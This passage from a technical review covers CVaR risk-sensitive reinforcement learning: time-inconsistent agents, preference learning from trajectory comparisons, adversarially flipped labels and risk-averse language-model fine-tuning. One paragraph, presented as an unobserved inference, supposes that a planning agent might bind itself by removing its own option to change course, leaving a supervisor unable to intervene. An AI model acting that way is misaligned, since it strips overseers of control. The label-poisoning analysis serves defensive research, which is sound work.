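In Bäuerle and Ott's version, all the step rewards go into the threshold and only the final shortfall counts, so the agent gets no feedback until the end, which makes learning harder. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, point out a further problem in endless, discounted tasks. Since there are no step rewards, each update only multiplies the estimated future values by the discount factor. If the estimates start bounded, as they normally do in a learning program, repeated updates shrink them to zero. The true values can stay nonzero only because they grow without limit as the threshold rises.

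Muni and colleagues' remedy is to reward the agent at each step for reducing the shortfall. In terms of the running threshold, the new reward is

(b)+ − (b − r)+

where r is the original reward. With a threshold of 10 and rewards of 4, 3 and 5, the remaining shortfall goes from 10 to 6, 3 and 0. The agent receives 4, 3 and 3, and the last two points don't count because they lie above the threshold. Without discounting, the new rewards always add up to the initial shortfall minus the final one. The initial shortfall is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. Muni and colleagues prove the corresponding result with discounting, and also that repeated updates now converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point.

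A computer has to round the threshold to a grid. Rounding it one way gives an upper bound on the best CVaR, and rounding it the other way gives a lower bound. The bounds move closer together as the grid gets finer. The error bound is proportional to the grid spacing divided by α, so guaranteeing the same accuracy for rarer outcomes takes a finer grid. The agent can also learn efficiently from experience despite the larger state. Once it has seen a transition and its reward, it can calculate how any threshold would have changed, so it updates its estimates for all of them at once.

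Muni and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. They used 5,000 threshold values and ran each algorithm ten times. A single run produced policies for values of α from 0.01 to 1. As α fell, the robot switched to a longer route with fewer craters. The version that learned from experience closely matched the one that knew all the probabilities, except at α of about 0.5 to 0.6, where the preferred route changes.

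All of these tests used problems small enough to store every state in a table. The redistribution also gives no earlier feedback to an agent that is judged only at the end, because r is zero until the last step and the shortfall doesn't change before then.

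## Committing, replanning or foreseeing: what a trained agent does midway

A running threshold keeps an agent to its plan only if the agent still uses the threshold when the database goes down. The agent might instead re-evaluate its options without it at that point, or foresee that it will do so and plan accordingly. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) described all three behaviours in people who spread their spending over time.

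### Three agents and an offer of 4.5

Strotz deliberately left risk out of his theory, in which people change their plans because a pleasure counts for more as its date approaches. He showed that they are sure to keep to their plans only if they discount the future at a constant rate. Constant discounting therefore plays roughly the same role for timing as exponential utility does for risk.

He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, give definitions that work for any criterion:

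- A committed agent finds the best strategy once, at the start, and carries it out.
- A naive replanner finds the best strategy afresh at every step but carries out only its first action, because at the next step it starts again.
- A sophisticated planner chooses the action that is best now, given the actions it will actually choose later.

If J is the criterion and û the sophisticated planner's strategy, then at time t in state x,

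û(t, x) = the action a that maximizes J(t, x; a now, û afterwards).

The planner can solve this by working backwards from its last choice. He and Zhou treat the agent at different times as separate players in a game. They call a strategy an intra-personal equilibrium if none of these players wants to depart from it. *Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) uses the same three types of agent for a shareholder who decides when a company should pay dividends.

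The three agents, which all use CVaR at level 0.5, behave differently when the supervisor offers a sure 4.5 for skipping the database task. The committed agent and the naive replanner both enter because they value the task at 5, but only the committed agent gambles if the database is down. The sophisticated planner foresees that it would switch to the short report, so it values the task at 4 and takes the 4.5.

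| | Choice at the start | If the database is down | CVaR, α = 0.5 | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | Enters | Gambles | 5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Naive | Enters | Short report | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Sophisticated | Takes 4.5 | – | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

By the original criterion, an agent that can't commit gains half a point from foresight. But the naive replanner has a much higher average than the sophisticated planner, and the sophisticated planner has the best worst case. He and Zhou argue that no common standard can rank the three types. They cite a 1999 result by O'Donoghue and Rabin in which a sophisticated agent with a bias toward the present collects a reward too early and ends up worse off in the long run than a naive one. The sophisticated agent knows that it won't be patient later, so it has less reason to be patient now. Naivety can also do harm. In a 2012 model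 by Barberis, a naive gambler accepts a series of unfavourable casino bets and stops only once it is ahead.

Foresight can even lead an agent to a plan that it has no reason to like at any time. *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (2023) constructs a deterministic problem in which another plan dominates the only equilibrium. The paper questions why an agent would treat its future selves as opponents.

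The three types behave alike if the criterion is time-consistent, as *General Stopping Behaviors of Naive and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (2017) points out. For example, an entropic agent of any type with β = 0.1 turns down the 4.5 and gambles during the outage.

### What a binding device is worth

Suppose someone offers the sophisticated planner a device that forces it to gamble if the database is down. If the planner had to do the task, it would give up almost a point from every score to get the device, but with the offer of 4.5 available, it would give up at most 0.5 points. In general, the value of such a device is the value of the best plan minus the value of the best plan the agent would carry out unaided. This difference is never negative, and it is zero for an agent that never reverses.

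The naive replanner would gain more from the device, because its result would rise from 4 to 5, but it would give up nothing to get it because it already expects to gamble. An agent that applies CVaR at every step also takes the 4.5, but it would not want the device, because a plan that forces it to gamble scores 1 under its nested criterion.

People pay for such devices too. Strotz had his university salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought people would bind themselves more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities, but uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open.

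In the database example, this drawback depends on what the device fixes. Suppose again that the agent discovers during the outage that reconstruction works only one time in ten. If the device fixes the action, the agent still gambles. If it fixes a threshold of 10, the agent compares an expected shortfall of 8.2 for the gamble with 6 for the short report, and hands in the report. Fixing the threshold therefore prevents a change in the agent's criterion from altering the plan, but still lets the agent respond to new facts.

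A sophisticated agent without a threshold might look for cruder ways to bind itself. It could start the reconstruction automatically and give up its own permission to submit a short report. A supervisor who wanted to intervene during the outage might then no longer have the option of a short report. This is an inference from the value of binding, and researchers have not observed it in a trained agent.

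### Is it rational to keep to the plan?

Bradley and Stefansson describe a long debate, involving Machina and McClennen among others, about whether sequences of choices show some kinds of risk aversion to be irrational. The debate began with the Allais paradox, in which people value certainty in a way that no utility function can reproduce. The same question applies to an agent that uses CVaR, because it doesn't maximize the expectation of any fixed utility function.

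Strotz's basic argument for replanning is that following an old plan isn't rational if a different plan is best now. During the outage, the agent can no longer score 10. Intending to gamble might have been useful earlier, but that doesn't give the agent a reason to gamble now.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle illustrates this objection. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin the following afternoon. You get the money before it is time to drink, so by then drinking can only make you ill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that you should drink if you did well to adopt the plan to drink. In their view, a rational agent deliberates in whatever way best serves its concerns, even when a resulting action doesn't. This position, called resolute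 choice, also supports gambling during the outage. Many philosophers see its support for drinking the toxin as a reason to reject it.

The database example supports resoluteness better than the toxin example does. Drinking the toxin brings no benefit, whereas gambling has a higher average than the short report even during the outage, 5 against 4. If the developer runs the task many times and judges the whole record, the other outcomes also actually occur, since about half of those episodes end with a 10.

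But each report may go to a different person. A user whose database is down has an even chance of getting a report that scores 1, and might reasonably prefer the sure 4. A better average over the worst half of all reports doesn't help that user. So the argument for commitment is stronger when one person bears the results of all the episodes than when each episode affects a different person.

Michael Bratman offers a more moderate defence of plans. He thinks a rational planner should consider how it will regard its choice once the plan is over, and usually avoid changes it will regret. This works well for someone who is saving for retirement and wants to spend the money today. It helps less during the outage, because the agent may regret either choice. It may regret the gamble if it ends with a 1, and the short report if it learns that reconstruction would have worked. In later work, Bratman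 suggests that a plan may put pressure on an agent to change its present preferences, so that it can follow the plan without acting against them. Pflug and Pichler's adjusted levels can be read as an exact rule for such a change. During the outage, the agent raises its level from 0.5 to 1 and then prefers to gamble.

For a person, it may be unclear which self should decide. Strotz compared an individual over time to an infinity of individuals and thought this made it unclear what respecting a consumer's wishes means. A developer can settle the question for an agent by choosing the criterion and the time at which it applies, but the trained agent may not follow that criterion.

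### Which agent training selects

Suppose a developer trains an agent to maximize the static CVaR of its final scores. Training compares whole policies by the scores they produce, so it favours a policy that gambles during the outage, with a CVaR of 5, over one that hands in the short report, with a CVaR of 4. The trained agent may then gamble simply because training linked that action to that situation. It needs no willpower or commitment device, since it applies no second criterion during the outage.

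This argument assumes that the policy can use any relevant part of its history. Suppose the database is always down, and the agent first writes an introduction that earns 0 or 6 points with equal probability. It then chooses between 4 more points for certain and a gamble that adds 9 or 1 with equal probability. At α = 0.5, the best plan is to gamble after a poor introduction and take the 4 after a good one, which gives a CVaR of 5. If the agent can't tell how the introduction went, it has to use the same rule in both cases, and every such rule gives a CVaR of 4, even one that chooses at random. Muni and colleagues note that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR, which improve a policy through many small adjustments, search only for memoryless policies like these.

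Gradual training can also stop at the wrong plan. In the version with the sure 4.5, suppose the agent starts by entering the task only one time in ten. Its overall CVaR is about 4.33 if it gambles on those occasions and 4.45 if it hands in the short report, while skipping the task every time gives 4.5. Small changes therefore lead it toward the short report and away from the task, which is how the sophisticated planner behaves. If an agent with the same objective starts by always entering the task, its CVaR rises steadily from 4 to 5 as it gambles more often, so small changes lead it toward gambling.

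The same calculation suggests that naive behaviour should be hard to sustain in a task the agent practises often. If something else fixes what the agent does during an outage, entering is still worth 4 and skipping 4.5, so training on final scores favours skipping. The agent learns this from results, without having to predict its own behaviour. It could remain naive in unfamiliar tasks, where it does have to predict what it will do.

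Replanning can still arise in several ways. These are inferences from how such systems work, and none of the studies in this section tests them in a language model.

One is search at the time of decision, which many agents use to simulate possible continuations and choose among them. If the search applies CVaR at level 0.5 to continuations that begin during the outage, the agent chooses the short report, even though its policy alone would have gambled.

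Lost context has a similar effect. An agent on a long task may have to summarize or delete earlier parts of its transcript. If it loses the score so far or the original threshold, it may have to choose a new threshold from its current position, which would lead it to hand in the short report.

Developers may also start some training episodes in the middle of a task, for example to give the agent more practice with outages. This changes which episodes are in the tail. If the developer applies CVaR at level 0.5 to the pooled scores of all episodes, the short report becomes the better choice once more than a quarter of the episodes start during an outage. If half of them do, gambling is worth 3 and the short report is still worth 4.

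Finally, an agent may learn a general preference for safe options. If the locally safe option was also best for the whole episode in nearly all its training tasks, an agent that follows the original criterion and one that avoids risk at every choice would get nearly the same final scores. The two would act differently only in a task like the database example, where the best cautious plan includes a gamble.

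### Choosing actions by the CVaR of what is left

One widely used design in distributional reinforcement learning makes replanning part of the learning algorithm. To make the agent cautious, it has the agent choose, in each state, the action whose return-to-go has the highest CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022) prove in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this rule can fail to find both the best static policy and the best nested one.

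The proof uses two small problems. For one choice of numbers, with the scores multiplied by ten, an agent has up to two attempts at a task. Each attempt fails with probability 0.6, and the agent scores 10 if either succeeds and 0 if both fail. Making both attempts has a static CVaR of 2.8 at level 0.5. The agent can also choose a safe option that scores 1.

In the first problem, the agent must choose at the start between the safe option and both attempts. An agent following the rule compares 1 with 2.8 and chooses the attempts, which is correct by the static criterion. A nested agent takes the safe 1, because it values one attempt at 0 and therefore values two successive attempts at 0.

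In the second problem, the agent always makes the first attempt and can take the safe 1 only if that attempt fails. The rule assigns the remaining attempt a value of 0, so the agent takes the 1. This gives the whole episode a static CVaR of 1, although making the second attempt would have given 2.8. The rule therefore departs from the static optimum in this problem and from the nested optimum in the first.

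In both problems, the best static policy depends only on the current state, so the agent would need no memory to follow it. The error therefore comes from reapplying the level, not from forgetting. The rule matches He and Zhou's definition of a sophisticated planner, because the distributions it compares already reflect the agent's later choices. An agent that uses this rule on the database task would take the 4.5.

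Lim and Malik's remedy uses a running threshold both to choose actions and to update the estimates. They prove that the best policy is a stable point of the new update if that policy is unique, depends only on the state, and meets a further condition on the thresholds that can arise. They leave open whether learning reaches that point when it starts elsewhere. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) repeats this criticism and adds that the threshold comes from an estimated distribution, so errors in the estimate can also worsen the policy.

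One of Lim and Malik's experiments shows that the rule can be too cautious even when nothing has gone wrong. An agent makes three choices in a row between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. If it must use the same action throughout, the riskier one is better for α above about 0.63, because good and bad luck partly cancel over three steps. At the last step only one reward remains, and an agent that applies CVaR to that reward alone switches to the safer action for any α below about 0.83. For α between about 0.63 and 0.83, it is therefore more cautious at the last step than it should be. The threshold method did better at every level they tested.

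It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, both on simulated prices and on real ones from 2016 to 2019, with the largest gaps at low α. In the Atari game Asterix, an agent using the standard rule at α = 0.25 had a lower average and a worse tail than one trained only on the mean. The comparison used three training runs, stopped after 30 million steps, and Lim and Malik say that longer training might change the outcome. Still, the result suggests that a cautious rule for each action may not protect even the worst episodes.

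### How language models revise their choices

Language-model agents usually reason in text before each action, and researchers can interrupt the reasoning to see which action the model currently favours. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The model had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a direction immediately.

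Across 1,276 decisions, the preferred action changed 6.0 times on average before it settled. The median settling point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. Where the text also stated a decision explicitly, the preference had almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens (word fragments).

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about its current situation, and at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of 682 changes of action. So a language model can change its preferred action repeatedly without correcting a fact. These changes differ from a CVaR agent's reversal because each took place within a single decision. The grid contained no chance events, and the model's input included none of its earlier moves, so it had no earlier plan to keep or abandon.

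In another part of the experiment, the researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice in every case where its eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases. Writing a plan or threshold into the transcript would therefore plausibly help an agent stick to it, but a later sentence urging caution could also make the agent abandon it.

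Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, asked how stable a model's caution is. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone in wind, ranking patients by urgency and investing money. Each participant rated the risk, then chose how cautiously to act. When a model gave similar ratings, it usually made the same choice, from 80% of the time for Grok 4 to nearly 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

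Five of the six models also kept nearly the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the order in the drone task was only weakly related to the order in the other tasks, so the evidence for a general risk attitude depends heavily on excluding Grok 4. The models also responded more sharply to higher risk in some tasks than in others.

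Perfectly stable caution would not make a model time-consistent. The naive replanner abandons its plan because its CVaR level never changes. Sun and colleagues reset the models' memory between repeated trials, so their results don't show whether caution changes within an episode.

Answers to simple gambles may also be a poor guide to behaviour in longer tasks. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) measured models' social preferences with 15 standard tests, then had the models play three games about sharing resources. The test results did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to one game helped to predict play in the others. The study covered preferences about fairness and the environment, not risk, but a developer who judges a model's attitude to risk from one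 question about a 50% gamble could face the same problem.

### A test for plan reversal

None of these three studies tests whether a language model plans to take a risk and then backs out when the time comes. Shefrin (2025) gives this as a typical way people are dynamically inconsistent. The database example could test this directly in models. The researcher would state all the odds in advance, record the model's plan, reveal whether the database is down and record the model's choice. The offers of 4.5 and of a binding device would then distinguish between the possible explanations.

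| Criterion and type of agent | Offered a sure 4.5 | Placed in the task with the database down | Offered a guarantee that it will gamble, for 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Enters | Gambles | Refuses |
| Static CVaR, committed | Enters | Gambles | Refuses |
| Static CVaR, naive | Enters | Short report | Refuses |
| Static CVaR, sophisticated | Takes 4.5 | Short report | Pays |
| Nested CVaR | Takes 4.5 | Short report | Refuses |

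The first two agents behave alike in this table, so the researcher would also have to offer a sure 6 to tell them apart. An agent that maximizes the mean would refuse it because it values the task at 7.5, while the committed CVaR agent would accept.

Language models change their answers for many reasons, so the test needs a baseline. The researcher could ask for the plan twice before revealing anything and count how often it changes. If the agent genuinely reverses its plan, it would switch from the gamble to the short report more often after the outage than in this baseline. In another version, the episode would begin with the database already down. A committed agent that uses its history would then take the short report, although it gambles when the same outage occurs partway through a longer episode.

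Instructing the model to maximize the average score of its worst half of episodes would mainly test whether it can apply a stated criterion. To find out what training selects, the researcher would have to train a model on the static CVaR of its final scores and then give it new tasks with the same structure. In half of the runs, the researcher should delete the original plan from the transcript before the outage. If the model gambles only when it can still read the plan, its commitment depends on the transcript, and a routine summary that omits the plan could remove that commitment.

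## What human comparisons of whole trajectories can teach a risk-averse learner

A developer needs final scores to train an agent on their CVaR. A learner can recover these scores from enough comparisons of finished runs, but it can't learn from those comparisons how cautious to be.

### What the choices reveal

The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the rule

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))

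where τ₁ and τ₂ are trajectories, r is the final score and σ, the link function, turns a lead in score into a probability. (Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve.) The learner has to know σ in advance, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because a steeper curve with smaller leads would explain the same choices.

The link function therefore also fixes the unit of the scores. One point is the lead that wins 73% of comparisons, so the size of a point depends on how consistently the judge chooses. If a second judge had the same opinions but half as much noise, the fitted scores would be twice as far apart. The ranking of policies by CVaR at a given level would stay the same, but an entropic agent with a fixed β could choose a different policy.

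None of these choices involves risk. By the time the judge sees two reports, the database has been up or down and the reconstruction has worked or failed. A judge who loves gambling can prefer a 9 to a 4, and a 4 to a 1, just as often as a judge who hates it, and their labels would then produce the same reward model.

To learn the judge's attitude to risk, the developer has to ask about something uncertain. For example, the judge could choose between a report that certainly scores 4 and a gamble that yields a 9 with probability p and otherwise a 1. The value of p at which the judge is indifferent depends on the judge's criterion:

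| Judge's criterion | Indifferent at p = |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.375 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Entropic, β = 0.2 | 0.57 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 0.69 |

A single answer would not be enough to tell, because an entropic judge with β of about 0.34 would also say 0.69. The developer could instead show the judge ten runs from each of two policies and ask which policy is better. Preference learning includes comparisons of policies, but Zhao and colleagues report that most work compares trajectories.

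Otherwise the developer has to choose α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) find no generally accepted way to do this in any field that uses CVaR. People follow regulations or try several values, typically 0.1 to 0.01 in energy applications. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating α from behaviour, as Gagne and Dayan did with the two-step task.

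If a judge dreads disasters and ranks them far below everything else, an agent that maximizes the mean score will avoid them without any added risk aversion, but only if the size of a score gap reflects how much worse the disaster is. Comparisons measure large gaps badly. A run 5 points below a decent one still wins about 7 of 1,000 comparisons with it, while a run 10 or 20 points below will usually win none. The learner can't tell a 10-point gap from a 20-point gap unless it also sees runs of intermediate quality, yet CVaR depends on exactly how bad the worst runs are.

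### Scoring the trajectory as a whole

Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, RA-PbRL (risk-aware preference-based reinforcement learning), assumes that the final score is a weighted sum of known features of the complete trajectory, such as whether the conclusion is correct and whether the agent sent a rude e-mail. The learner has to estimate the weights. The algorithm does not need a reward for each step, but if the features count how often the agent took each action in each state, the score is an ordinary sum of step rewards.

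The developer can choose a static objective or a nested one, which the planner computes by working backwards from the scores of complete histories. In both cases, the policy may use the full history.

Each episode then goes as follows:

1. The learner estimates the probability of each next state from the transitions it has seen, and keeps every set of probabilities that fits them well enough.
2. It fits the feature weights to the judge's choices by least squares, and again keeps every set of weights that fits well enough.
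3. It drops a policy if some other policy beats it under all the remaining probabilities and weights.
4. From the policies that are left, it picks the two whose values could differ most, runs each once, and asks the judge to compare the two trajectories.

Zhao and colleagues bound the regret, the total amount by which the policies the learner runs fall short of the best one. For both objectives, the bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, K, so running four times as many episodes about halves the bound on average regret per episode.

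For static CVaR, the bound is proportional to 1/α. The nested bound has a further factor of 1/√p, where p is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state. If p is 1 in 10,000, this factor is 100. A matching lower bound shows that the factor is unavoidable in the hardest problems, because a nested value can depend heavily on a state that the learner almost never sees.

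The guarantee assumes that a planner can find the best policy given the model. Doing so takes a lot of computation even in a small test problem, where four states, three actions and six steps allow almost 250,000 histories from one starting state. RA-PbRL had lower regret there than a risk-neutral method. Zhao and colleagues also adapted it to a simulated running robot, using 10,000 preferences and 10 million time steps. A program derived those preferences from the robot's total reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether people's judgments fit the model.

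### Two policies the judge cannot tell apart

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which two policies produce the same distribution of final scores but have different nested values. The printed rewards and probabilities contain slips and don't yield the printed results. Swapping the probabilities in the second step and changing two of the rewards makes the distributions match, as intended. With all scores multiplied by ten, the example is then:

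| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| After the first outcome (50%) | 4 (90%) or 3 (10%) | 6 (90%) or 3 (10%) |
| After the second outcome (50%) | 6 (90%) or 7 (10%) | 4 (90%) or 7 (10%) |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.2 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.2 | 3.5 | 4 |

Under either policy, the final score is 3 or 7 with probability 5% each, and 4 or 6 with probability 45% each. The worst fifth of the outcomes contains all the 3s and some of the 4s, and averages 3.75. The nested calculation first values the two branches separately, at 3.5 and 6 for A and at 4.5 and 4 for B. It then keeps only the worse branch, which gives 3.5 for A and 4 for B.

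A judge who compares a run of A with a run of B will pick each policy half the time, no matter how many pairs they see. The learner can still compute both nested values, because it observes the transitions as well as the verdicts. But the developer cannot find out from comparisons of finished runs whether the difference between 3.5 and 4 should matter, because that difference comes entirely from when the agent receives information.

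### Splitting the verdict into steps

An earlier algorithm does use step rewards. In *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) assume that the judge's score is a sum of unknown rewards, one for each step. The learner runs an arbitrary policy once and stores the trajectory as a reference. In each later episode, it picks the most favourable rewards and transition probabilities that fit the data, plans for nested CVaR, and runs the resulting policy. The judge then says whether the new trajectory is better than the reference.

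The regret bound again grows with √K, but it also contains the factor α^(−(H+1)/2), where H is the number of steps. For ten steps, this factor is about 45 at α = 0.5 and about 316,000 at α = 0.1. A nested value can depend on a chain of events with a probability of roughly α^H, and the learner must experience such chains to learn about them. Chen and colleagues prove that such exponential growth is unavoidable in general for a related problem with known rewards.

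Zhao and colleagues correctly object that comparisons of whole trajectories don't determine the step rewards. If a run totals 7 points, the agent might have earned 3 and then 4, or 5 and then 2. But moving a point from a later step to an earlier one doesn't change the nested value at the start, provided that every trajectory keeps its total, because CVaR rises by exactly the amount of any reward the agent already has. This also follows from their own lemma, by which the nested value computed from step rewards equals the one computed from the totals when the score is the sum of those rewards.

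They also object that comparing with a random reference makes the regret grow in proportion to K. That follows if each episode's regret includes both trajectories in the comparison, as in their own definition. Chen and colleagues run the reference only once, so in their setting its regret is counted only once.

A stronger objection is that some verdicts can't be written as a sum of scores for individual steps. For example, a grader might take off three points whether the agent sends one rude e-mail or ten, and a fixed penalty for each e-mail can't represent that.

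### How people judge an episode that is over

Psychologists have found that people looking back on an experience give a lot of weight to its most intense moment and its end, and little to how long it lasted. In a 1993 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and co-workers had people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about a degree. Most of them chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more.

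A learner that assumes additive rewards can fit the preference for the longer trial only by giving the extra 30 seconds a positive reward. It would then wrongly count water that is slightly less cold as a benefit wherever it occurred, including in the middle of an episode.

Suppose instead that the final score is the average of the worst moment and the last one. An episode whose moments rate 6, 2 and 4 scores 3. Adding a moment rated 8 at the beginning changes nothing, but adding it at the end raises the score to 5, so an agent could learn to add pleasant endings. To plan for this score, the agent needs to remember only the worst moment so far, because it will see the last one when it gets there. RA-PbRL could represent the score with the worst and last moments as features, but the developer would have to know that the judge responds to these moments and be able to measure them.

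This kind of judging also adds caution that α doesn't control. Even an agent that maximizes the mean of these scores will avoid a single terrible moment within an episode. If the developer applies CVaR to the scores, the agent will also avoid episodes that turn out badly overall. Lowering α to prevent terrible moments could therefore make the agent more cautious than the developer intended.

### When some of the labels are false

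In the models so far, a judge who makes a surprising choice does so by chance. Ni and Lai consider an adversary who sees each honest label and can reverse up to C of them over K episodes. Each episode produces one comparison with a fixed reference trajectory, and the learner knows C, or at least an upper limit on it. If the learner knows the transition probabilities, its regret under static CVaR is at most of the order of

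(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα)

apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here d is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the link function over the scores that can occur.

The first term is the error from learning from honest labels, and the second is the error from the reversed ones. The second grows faster as α shrinks. CVaR can give a trajectory in the bad tail a weight of up to 1/α, but the average weight is 1. That average limits the total effect of ordinary estimation errors, whereas the error from a reversed label may fall entirely on trajectories with the maximum weight. At α = 0.05, the first term is about 4.5 times as large as it would be for the mean, and the second is 20 times as large. These are upper limits, so a reversed label may do less damage in practice.

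The problem of measuring disasters returns in the constant κ. With the logistic curve, 1/κ is about 150 if every score is within 5 points of the reference, and about 22,000 if scores can be 10 points away. A comparison adds very little information when the judge's answer is nearly certain.

CVaR can also magnify a learner's errors about the world by a factor of up to 1/α. In Ni and Lai's example, an agent scores 0 with probability p, where p is at most α, and 1 otherwise, so its CVaR is 1 − p/α. At α = 0.05, a learner that underestimates p by one percentage point overestimates the CVaR by 0.2.

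Their defence is to give less weight to a comparison if the trajectory has an unfamiliar combination of features, because a false label on such a trajectory can distort the estimate most. The learner sets the weight before it sees the label, so the adversary can't influence the weight. They tested this on a simulated two-step problem with α = 0.2, 6,000 episodes and 20 reversed labels, using four kinds of attack and ten trials for each. The table gives the range of average total regret across the attacks.

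| | Weighted comparisons | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transition probabilities known | 2,603 to 2,700 | 5,367 to 5,505 |
| Transition probabilities learned | 3,559 to 3,630 | 5,943 to 6,026 |

Both versions allow for false labels when they estimate how uncertain the scores are. A third learner, which assumed that all labels were honest, sometimes had lower regret than either, but its range of plausible scores stopped containing the true ones as the attacks grew. With known transition probabilities, the range contained the true scores throughout 80% of trials with 60 reversed labels, but it did so in none of the trials with 80 reversed labels (1.3% of all labels). In this test, allowing for false labels kept the uncertainty estimate reliable but could reduce performance.

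### Which variation a cautious language model avoids

A language model's score can vary because prompts differ in difficulty and because the model picks its words partly at random. Researchers have applied risk measures to these sources of variation in different ways.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) presented an early method, RA-RLHF, in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. The model answers a batch of prompts, a fixed reward model scores the answers, and training uses only those with the lowest scores. Training starts with the full batch and gradually narrows to the worst fraction α, so that the model first sees enough good answers to learn from. This approximates static CVaR over prompts and answers together, so an answer can fall into the tail just because its prompt was hard.

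The tests used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In one task, the model had to finish a film review in a positive tone. In the other two, it had to continue online comments and other texts without being toxic. The table shows average scores on the worst prompts (higher is better).

| | Ordinary RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
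| Online comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxic prompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The GPT-2 results come from three training runs and the GPT-J result from one. For film reviews, the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51, so that difference is uncertain. The "worst" cases are the most negative or toxic prompts, not the worst of the model's possible answers to a given prompt. So the results show better handling of hard prompts but give little evidence about rare bad answers to ordinary ones.

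Liu and colleagues define the objective differently. They compute CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt, then average the results across prompts. (They attribute this objective to RA-RLHF as well, although that algorithm selects the worst answers from the whole batch.) Suppose a model always scores 8 on an easy prompt and 2 on a hard one, and both prompts are equally common. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of all the answers pooled together is 2. The average of the two separate CVaRs is 5, the same as the mean, because the answers to each prompt don't vary. So if a model reliably harms the few users who ask a certain kind of question, only the pooled CVaR gives those users extra weight.

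The two objectives also lead to different choices in the database example, if the state of the database counts as part of the prompt. The pooled version is static CVaR and favours gambling, by 5 to 4. The per-prompt version computes CVaR over what happens after the coin flip, then takes the plain mean over the flip, so it favours the short report, by 7 to 5.5. Because this measure is nested, a model that applies it again after reading the prompt has no reason to change its plan.

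Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input, so that a user can choose the level of caution for each request. A small network turns α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which adds about 1% to the number of parameters. They trained Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and tested it at the levels in between. These are the CVaR results for a task in which the model had to avoid harmful answers:

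| | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| RA-RLHF trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Separate RA-RLHF model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Single model with α as input | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

The single model almost matches the four specialized ones. So does the model that always uses α = 0.1, which even beats the one trained at 0.9 when the test level is 0.8. On this task, the developer could have fixed α at a low value. There is more of a trade-off on film reviews, where at a test level of 0.8 the model trained at 0.9 scores 0.89 and the one trained at 0.1 scores 0.79, though the standard deviations are about 0.25.

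A short calculation suggests that these differences come from imperfect training. The objective subtracts a penalty from each answer's score r, leaving

G = r − λ log(π/π_ref)

where π is the model's probability of giving that answer, π_ref is the reference model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of G is highest when π is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/λ), and G is then the same for every answer. For example, take two answers that score 1 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference model. With λ = 1, the best probabilities are 73% and 27%, and G is 0.62 for both answers. A constant has no bad tail, so its CVaR equals its mean at every α. No other policy can do better, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and no policy has a higher mean.

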